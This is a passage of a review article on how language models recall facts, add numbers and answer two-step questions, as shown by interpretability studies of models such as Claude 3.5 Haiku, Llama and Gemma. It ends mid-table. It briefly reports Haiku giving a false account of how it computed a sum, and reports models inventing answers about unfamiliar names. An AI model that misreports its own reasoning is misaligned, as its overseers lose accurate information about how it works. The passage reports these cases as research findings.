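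Agarwal's result could mean that the model uses the relation to look up only the requested fact, as an older account of recall holds. It could also be explained by addition. The copied state would already be promoting languages, later heads would add words connected with France, and "French" would be promoted by both. The result establishes an order, but it is consistent with both accounts.

There is stronger evidence of redundancy at the earlier stage, where the model looks up facts about the subject. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need for this lookup, using 2,000 prompts per model. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process Merkel's name. At the layers in between, they used activations from a prompt about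 Bill Gates. They looked for sets of layers that still produced "German" but failed if any one of them was removed.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search use deeper layers, and it found a different sufficient set for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. The sets are alternatives to one another, but each needs all of its layers. However, two sets can share layers, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deeper ones play this role in a normal run.

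The lookup stage also varies between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early MLP layers badly damages recall in small GPT and Llama models, while in Qwen models, blocking early attention layers also badly damages it.

Researchers still use the additive account, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents as a refinement of the standard picture. But the detailed evidence for the four mechanisms comes from a small dataset and mostly from one 2023 model, with briefer checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. Agarwal and Hochman and colleagues intervened on whole token states or layers, so their results don't show whether newer models divide the mechanisms among heads in the same way.

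### When an answer competes with "I can't answer"

Pathways can also push towards different outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, and did the same for Michael Batkin. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan, but apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure named Batkin.

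On the Batkin question, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes an apology more strongly. Features that are active in almost any chat switch on the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the group further. On the Jordan question, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the sports pathway determines the answer.

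This competition differs from the summing in the Colosseum example because the "known answer" features help mainly by suppressing a competing pathway. The sports pathway is also active on the Batkin question, but its effect doesn't show in the reply. Disabling the "can't answer" pathway would therefore make the model guess, whereas disabling one of several redundant pathways would not change its behaviour.

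Some of the interventions worked as expected from the graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question didn't produce a refusal, and interesting effects generally required interventions far stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

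The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer production models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names, though this behavioural test can't show why.

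Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, an open model. One responds to familiar people, films, songs and cities, and another responds to unfamiliar ones. Strongly boosting the second feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. It also reduced the attention from fact-extracting heads to the entity's name. So a signal of unfamiliarity could both promote a refusal and weaken the subject's contribution to the sum.

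*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally relies on these two features. The original strong boost raised refusals to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the "unfamiliar" feature near the top of its natural range raised them by only 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no effect. A direction linked to refusing instructions had a large effect within its natural range, so the method can detect such effects. The high intervention strengths in Haiku raise the same doubt about whether that model normally relies on such features, although Che and Li didn't test it.

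A model that can tell whether an entity is familiar also doesn't necessarily refuse questions about unfamiliar ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve open models, and only Gemma-4-12B refused questions without intervention. Boosting a "familiarity" direction could lower its refusal rate for unfamiliar entities from 73% to 0%, and reducing it could raise the rate for famous ones from 24% to 100%. Qwen3-14B's activations also distinguished real from invented entities, but the model still confidently made up answers about obscure ones.

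Che and Li's results suggest that different models may organise this behaviour differently. They also tested a broader "unfamiliarity" direction, computed from the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from an unfamiliar entity to a familiar one reproduced 89% of the usual difference in refusals, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. We would expect this if several components carried the same information, though later components could also be compensating for the change. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse removed 61%, so the direction mattered to the behaviour but couldn't produce most of it alone.

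## Arithmetic: heuristics, lookup tables and algorithms side by side

Arithmetic is a good place to look for parallel mechanisms because researchers can test a model on every pair of two-digit numbers and already know several correct ways to add. Yet they have described addition in language models as a pair of pathways, a collection of small rules, a rotation, a set of separate digit sums, and a module used for several tasks. Some of these descriptions concern the same models.

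### A rough size and an exact last digit

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", two pathways operate at once, according to Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph. The first works with approximate values. One of its features responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and it activates another feature for sums near 92. The second pathway works with last digits. A "lookup table" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. Together, the two pathways promote the correct answer, 95.

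Neither pathway determines the answer alone. Suppose "near 92" covers 88 to 97. The first pathway then leaves ten candidates, and the second leaves every number ending in 5. Only 95 is on both lists. The parallel pathways in this well-known case are therefore complementary, not redundant. If one failed, the other would narrow the options but couldn't determine the answer.

If a model had to guess among the candidates below 100, it would be right about one time in ten with either pathway alone, one time in a hundred with neither, and every time with both. Removing either pathway would therefore lower accuracy by about 90 points, and removing both would lower it by about 99. This joint drop is much smaller than the sum of the separate drops, about 180 points, whereas with overdetermination or a full backup the joint drop is larger than the sum.

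As in the Colosseum example, the choice of metric affects which pathway is visible. Comparing the logits of 95 and 94 mainly shows the last-digit pathway, while comparing those of 95 and 85 mainly shows the size pathway.

Researchers at Anthropic also found the lookup feature active in text with no addition sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

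In an experiment on this citation, suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the output, but it weakened later features for the sum enough to change the prediction. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. This is good causal evidence that the lookup feature controls the last digit and that something else supplies the century and decade, although it concerns only one feature in one kind of text.

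Haiku gave a wrong explanation when asked how it got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for that conversation contained the same lookup and size features as the graph for the bare sum.

### A bag of heuristics

Open models show the same pattern of partial constraints on a larger scale. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered all four basic operations and used only numbers that each model reads as a single token. The main results come from Llama3-8B.

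Patching first revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. With every other component set to its average, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Patching individual neurons then showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

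Each of these neurons implements what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. The neuron activates when the numbers fit some pattern, and its output vector raises the logits of suitable answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore gives some support to the correct answer, 158, and the same support to many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or a pair of identical numbers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

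Nikankin and colleagues automatically compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that each type of heuristic should cover. If at least about 60% matched, they labelled the neuron with that heuristic, and a neuron could have several labels. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation this way. They chose the categories by inspecting activation patterns themselves, and they acknowledge that this could impose human ideas on the model.

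The sum 36 + 59 again serves as an example of how such rules can combine. The rules and scores below are invented, but the rules follow the types that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

| Rule that applies to 36 + 59 | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 70 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
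| The sum ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No single rule picks out 95, but 95 has the highest total. Removing any rule except the third produces a tie. Without the third, 95 still has the highest total because every number ending in 5 is odd, although its lead over 94 falls from 2 to 1. So one bag can contain both rules that the answer depends on and rules that partly duplicate others.

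The ablations fit this mixture. Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type and tested the model on prompts where that heuristic should apply. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on prompts where the heuristic should not apply. They say the model still answered many prompts correctly because some neurons don't respond to every prompt they should, and because the other heuristics still promote the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

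Llama3-8B's mistakes were less informative. On average, more heuristic neurons were relevant to the prompts it got wrong than to the prompts it got right. These neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. The ablations are strong evidence that many neurons that respond to different patterns jointly produce the answer. They are weaker evidence that there is no algorithm, because an algorithm running on a neural network must also consist of neurons that each respond to some pattern.

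### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such an algorithm for two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and for Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that these models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. Their formula for the representation of a number a is

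helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100]

The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each T is a period, so the position on its circle repeats every T numbers. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, maps these nine values into the residual stream. With a single period, the points would form an ordinary helix.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, as when the hour hand of a clock moves from 10 to 1 after three hours. This gives the "Clock" algorithm its name.

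| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Combined | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its approximate size |

The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that models need the smaller circles for this reason. A circle for odd and even numbers, for example, helps to separate 17 from 16 and 18. This looks a lot like the division of labour in Haiku, where one pathway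 supplies the approximate size and another the exact last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied GPT-J in most detail, divide its addition into four stages. The model represents each number as a helix at its own position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

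To test the representation, they ran the model on a different sum and patched in the helix formula's value for the correct first number. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for that number's real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Deleting only the helix directions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

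The evidence for the algorithm itself is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix for the sum appears after the right layers, but they couldn't isolate the step that creates it. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They also found the helix for the sum had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble".

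### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

The school method treats each digit position separately, and there is some evidence that models do this too. Quirke and Barez (2023) found in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer trained only on addition split the task into parallel streams for different digits and used different algorithms for different positions.

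*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same structure in general language models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. These models read a number like 347 as one token, so the input doesn't separate its digits. Baeumel and colleagues selected MLP neurons whose activity distinguished one-digit sums at a given position. For example, a neuron for the units position might respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, since both have 7 + 1 in that position.

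They then copied the activity of one group of neurons from another sum. In their example, the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578, and the units neurons receive their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answers 573, taking only the last digit from the second sum.

The intervention often failed to produce this result. In Llama 3 8B, it gave exactly the intended mixture on 51% of addition prompts when it targeted the units digit, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The hundreds intervention in the 8B model lowered the probability of the original answer by 77 percentage points, but only 46 of those points went to the intended answer. About 25 went to numbers that weren't any combination of digits from the two sums, so the intervention also disrupted the calculation in other ways.

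The digit circuits are also very large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The numbers may differ so much because being sensitive to a digit is a much looser requirement than being necessary for the answer.

Fully independent digit circuits would also get 36 + 59 wrong. The tens circuit would add 3 and 5 to get 8, missing the ten carried from the units, so the answer would be 85 instead of 95. Baeumel and colleagues excluded sums with carries from their main experiments. From a supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B, they concluded that these sums use the same mechanisms, but some information must still pass from one digit position to the next.

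### One adder for numbers, months and weekdays

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle, so it could rotate from August to February directly, but they found that it doesn't.

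A small part of the residual stream carried the result after layer 18. Copying that part from a month question into an ordinary sum made the model output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different outputs, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month. Copying also worked in the other direction. When copied into a month question, a state from "6+8=" made the model answer "February".

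Some of these outputs were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The circles they found also help explain the error. Their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle.

The patching also showed that many mistakes arise after the addition, when the model converts the total to a month. For example, the model answers incorrectly when asked for the month twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal results of such failed prompts into ordinary sums, 63% of the interventions produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example.

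In the layer 18 MLP, 28 of the neurons, about 0.2%, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%. Other parts of the model can sometimes produce the answer without the 28 neurons, since accuracy stayed at 24%, but the experiment doesn't show how.

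The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each working on the circle with one period. For 6 + 8, different clusters compute that the sum is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. Disabling the two neurons for odd and even numbers moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours. Removing the "odd" rule in the earlier table had the same kind of effect on 94.

These neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. A neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, and on the month, weekday and hour tasks, each signal depends mainly on a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The trigonometric identity for adding angles needs this kind of multiplication. On ordinary sums, however, both signals already depended on both numbers. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply signals this way, so GPT-J would need another method.

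One weakness is that steering the circles required large interventions. Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the size of the interventions by ten to change the answers reliably, which suggests that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation. They studied only Llama-3.1-8B and did not analyse how the model converts the number back to a month.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

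Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked a similar question about the bag of heuristics. They gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those on all three lists.

The lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when the shared neurons from lists of about 100 to 500 per layer were kept and the other late MLP neurons were replaced with their averages. Multiplication and division needed longer lists. Removing only the shared neurons badly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and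 earlier layers intact, so the formats may still differ in how the numbers reach the late layers.

Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that such failures mostly come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

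That conclusion is reasonable for the late neurons, but the experiment doesn't locate the original fault. These neurons promote the answer, so copying their activity from a successful run also copies much of the answer. The repair would work equally well if the model had processed the word problem incorrectly ten layers earlier.

The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. A neuron can help with both "36+59=" and a story about apples while following a slightly different rule in each. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the rate for addition was 53.9%. On average, the label sets overlapped by 64%.

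### Clock and Pizza: a controlled case

Small networks trained on a single task make it easier to see whether two mechanisms differ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Many of these networks placed the numbers on circles but then used the circles in different ways.

One type used the Clock algorithm and added the two angles. The other found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, and used its direction to identify the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. For a candidate answer c, each circle contributes one of these scores:

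Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, and k differs from circle to circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score comes from the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give this midpoint, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish them.

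The Pizza network's confidence in the right answer should depend on the distance between the two numbers, and the Clock network's should not. Zhong and colleagues scored both networks from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that distance mattered less. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits for each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

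The Pizza network ran several imperfect copies of its algorithm at once. With one circle left in place, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. The table shows the extra factor in the Pizza formula for the network's three main circles, which had k values of 3, 17 and 44. A value near 0 means the circle is almost useless for that pair of numbers.

| Difference between the two numbers | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 |
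|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

When the numbers differ by 1, all three circles contribute to the answer, but when they differ by 10, nearly all of the contribution comes from the second circle. The circles are therefore partly redundant for some inputs, while for others the model needs a particular one.

The same network had three further circles. Each was suited to the pairs that a main circle handled badly, but the three alone reached only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles formed early in training to cover the main circles' weaknesses, and that the network later stopped using them.

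Small design choices determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network could use attention, and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Some networks near the boundary may have used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Perfect accuracy was weak evidence of which mechanism a network used, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached it had circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers.

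*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm at a more abstract level, because both types of network approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem states that a number's remainders under suitable divisors identify it uniquely within a certain range. In the networks, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every cluster's set. The paper found this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' own Pizza networks and in a Clock network.

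Both claims can be true. The abstract description explains what the clusters have in common but omits that a Pizza circle fails when two numbers are opposite each other. Someone who wants to predict errors needs the more detailed description.

### Rival mechanisms, or one mechanism described in several ways

Much of the disagreement about language models looks like the disagreement about Clock and Pizza. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would assign it to the cluster for the circle with period 10, where it does part of a rotation together with its neighbours. Rules about ranges similarly resemble the large circles and the straight line. Haiku's lookup and size features also fit this pattern, although the evidence for circles and clusters comes from open models.

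If these accounts describe one mechanism, a change described in one should have a predictable effect in another. For example, rotating the period-10 circle from 5 to 8 during the sum 36 + 59 should switch off the neurons for sums ending in 5, switch on those for sums ending in 8, and produce 98. Feucht and colleagues provide part of this evidence by showing that each cluster writes to the circle whose period matches that of its activity. The evidence would be more convincing if the steering worked at natural strengths.

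If the mechanisms coexist, disabling one should leave the other partly working, and disabling both should do much more damage. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that deleting the helix directions did about as much harm as deleting the whole representation of a number, so there can't be much of a second route that reads the number in another form. Several mechanisms could still use the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for individual neurons recovered only about 75% of the real neurons' performance, and the missing part could be due to another mechanism or just an imperfect fit.

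The digit circuits are the hardest to fit into a single account. A circle with period 10 gives the units digit, but no circle gives the tens digit separately from the units. Yet in Naganna and colleagues' study, the most common label among the shared addition neurons was a digit pattern in the result, ahead of remainders and ranges. A useful test would be to copy the activity of the tens neurons while measuring every circle. If only the tens digit changes, the positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 should stay the same, and the position on the period-100 circle should move by a multiple of 36°.

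Rival accounts would predict different mistakes, as Clock and Pizza do. A faulty circle in a language model should cause errors that repeat at regular intervals, while a faulty heuristic should cause errors on the pairs of numbers it covers. These error patterns overlap when the heuristic depends on a remainder, so other heuristics, such as the rule for identical numbers, are more informative.

Finding the same representation in two models, or for two tasks, doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models universally have periodic number representations, but models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in their functional structure. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B represents the twelve months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add months.

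## Two-step questions: a direct association beside a genuine inference

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also go straight from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often appear together in text. Researchers call the first route two-hop reasoning and call Texas, the unstated middle term, the bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gives "Austin" a probability of 98% for this prompt.

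### The Dallas experiments

In Haiku's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features promote "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also connect to the "say Austin" features without going through Texas. Both routes promote the same word, as in the Colosseum example, but the graph doesn't show whether either route would be enough to produce it alone.

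Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting groups of features in the real model, setting them to −2 times their normal activity. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). The model still named a state capital, so the request for a capital must reach the output separately from the city. But both routes start at Dallas, so this experiment can't distinguish them. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital. The direct connection from Dallas was still in place but evidently wasn't strong enough to produce "Austin" under those conditions.

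They then inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Swapping in British Columbia produced "Victoria", and swapping in the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although these two swaps needed a stronger intervention (a multiplier of 8 instead of 2). No memorised link from Dallas would lead to Constantinople, so this is strong evidence that the model can look up a capital for whatever territory the middle step supplies.

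The swap is much weaker evidence about the direct route. Suppose the Texas features normally add 4 to the logit of "Austin", the direct connection adds 2, and effects scale with activity. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity changes their contribution from 4 to −8, so the total falls from 6 to −6 and "Sacramento" easily outranks "Austin". It probably would even if the direct connection added 0 or 5. To measure the direct route, researchers would have to block only the connection from Dallas to "say Austin" and record how far the logit of "Austin" falls, which they did not do in any of these interventions.

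Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same two routes in Gemma-2-2B, an open model that is much smaller. They found a Texas step as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

### Looking for the bridge inside the model

One way to tell the routes apart is to look for the bridge entity in the model's activity. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last, to show which words the stream already promotes. Another method, Patchscopes, copies an intermediate state into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. If the model then writes "Texas", the state contained information about Texas.

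*MicroLens* (2026) applied two lenses to Gemma-3-4B-it, another open model. On 25 questions about US cities, the state became readable before the capital, as we would expect if the model worked in two steps. Replacing the state at the city's token with a different one usually made the model answer with the new state's capital. This worked until about layer 25, by which point the final token had copied the state. On 77% of a further 51 questions, about cities around the world, the capital became readable through one of the lenses at the same layer as the country or earlier, as we would expect if the model had memorised a link between city and capital. The model may therefore answer two very similar kinds of question in different ways.

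*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found that tasks differ in how clearly intermediate answers appear. In Llama 3 (3B), this clarity correlated strongly with the geometry of the model's representations.

### Removing the questions a model could guess

The other approach is to choose questions for which a direct association is unlikely. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could reach that answer because Johansson's name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

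To exclude the first kind of shortcut, they kept a question only if none of about 4.8 billion documents mentioned both its first term and its answer. They also dropped people and universities whose country other models could guess from the name. To catch the second kind, they removed the specific information from each question (leaving, for example, "In the year the person was born...") and excluded the question if the model answered both versions correctly. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge first.

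The researchers gave the resulting 7,232 questions to 41 models and scored each model only on questions for which it could answer each step on its own.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The low overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions, since a year is the bridge in 6,975 of them and a country in only 166. The high country scores don't seem to come from shortcuts that the filter missed. When Yang and colleagues also excluded questions whose first term and answer appeared together in Google Search results, scores in the five models with enough questions left fell by an average of only 3% of their original value. They speculate that training data more often combines facts about countries.

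This study is also the source of the claim that performance falls by nearly a factor of three without shortcuts. Yang and colleagues built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of the filters. Averaged across models, the score on the filtered set was about a third of that on the comparison set. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as the drop in performance when direct shortcuts "are removed". The researchers compared different questions, scored in different ways, although that wording could suggest that they disabled a shortcut inside a model.

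Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which excludes guessable questions only if the model answered the full question correctly, so it removes only correct answers. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those are guessable, its score falls from 30% to 15 out of 85, or 18%, even if the model also used the bridge on some of the 15. The factor of three is good evidence that unfiltered tests overstate two-hop reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much a direct route contributed to any answer.

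Pan and colleagues also write that shortcut-prone questions bypass the bridge representation entirely, and they cite the same study. But that study's Patchscopes experiment, on the open model Mistral 7B, compared country questions with year questions rather than shortcut-prone questions with others. It extracted the bridge more often from the country questions, which models also answer better.

Yang and colleagues could apply the filter exactly only to OLMo 7B, because its developers published its training sequences in order. They found 110 questions for which the model learned both facts, was unlikely to be guessing, and never saw the first term and the answer in the same sequence. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, and it began answering 12 of those correctly only after learning both facts.

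### What networks learn from facts that researchers control

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about the training data by inventing the facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts linking 2,000 made-up entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-step questions with their answers, built from 95% of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own. They then tested the transformer on new combinations of facts.

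| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-step questions | Also seen in two-step questions | Perfect, after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Also seen in two-step questions | Improves later in training |
| Also seen in two-step questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

The network answered its training questions almost perfectly before it could answer new ones, so it apparently began by memorising. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether it had learned to use the bridge entity. By layer 5, this entity could be read from the network's state at the position of the first relation. They replaced that state with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. As training continued, the network answered correctly more often after this replacement, and its accuracy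 on new questions rose at the same time. Random noise in the same place damaged performance.

They also replaced the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, to check that the answer wasn't already stored at that relation's position. This is good evidence that the network learned a genuine inference, in which any representation of the right bridge would work.

The inference fails when the second fact appeared in training only on its own. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and the network learned to do this only for facts that served as second steps in training. Zhang and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could look up facts as the first did. Accuracy rose to 97% when the second fact had appeared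 only on its own, and to 84% when both facts had. On questions in natural language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different training set. Their training data contained no two-step questions, only facts of the form "a leads to b" and "b leads to c" and, in one condition, trivial examples of the form "b leads to b", which they call the identity bridge. Networks trained without these examples failed to get from a to c. When the examples were included, transformers in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma scored nearly 100% with one type of first step, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine.

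Lin and colleagues found that the identity examples can help the network through a shortcut. The network doesn't need to learn that b is the same thing as an answer and as a starting point, or to perform the two steps in turn. They analysed a simplified one-layer network in which each word contributes a fixed set of scores and the network adds them up. The invented numbers below show how this works.

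| Contribution to the score | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
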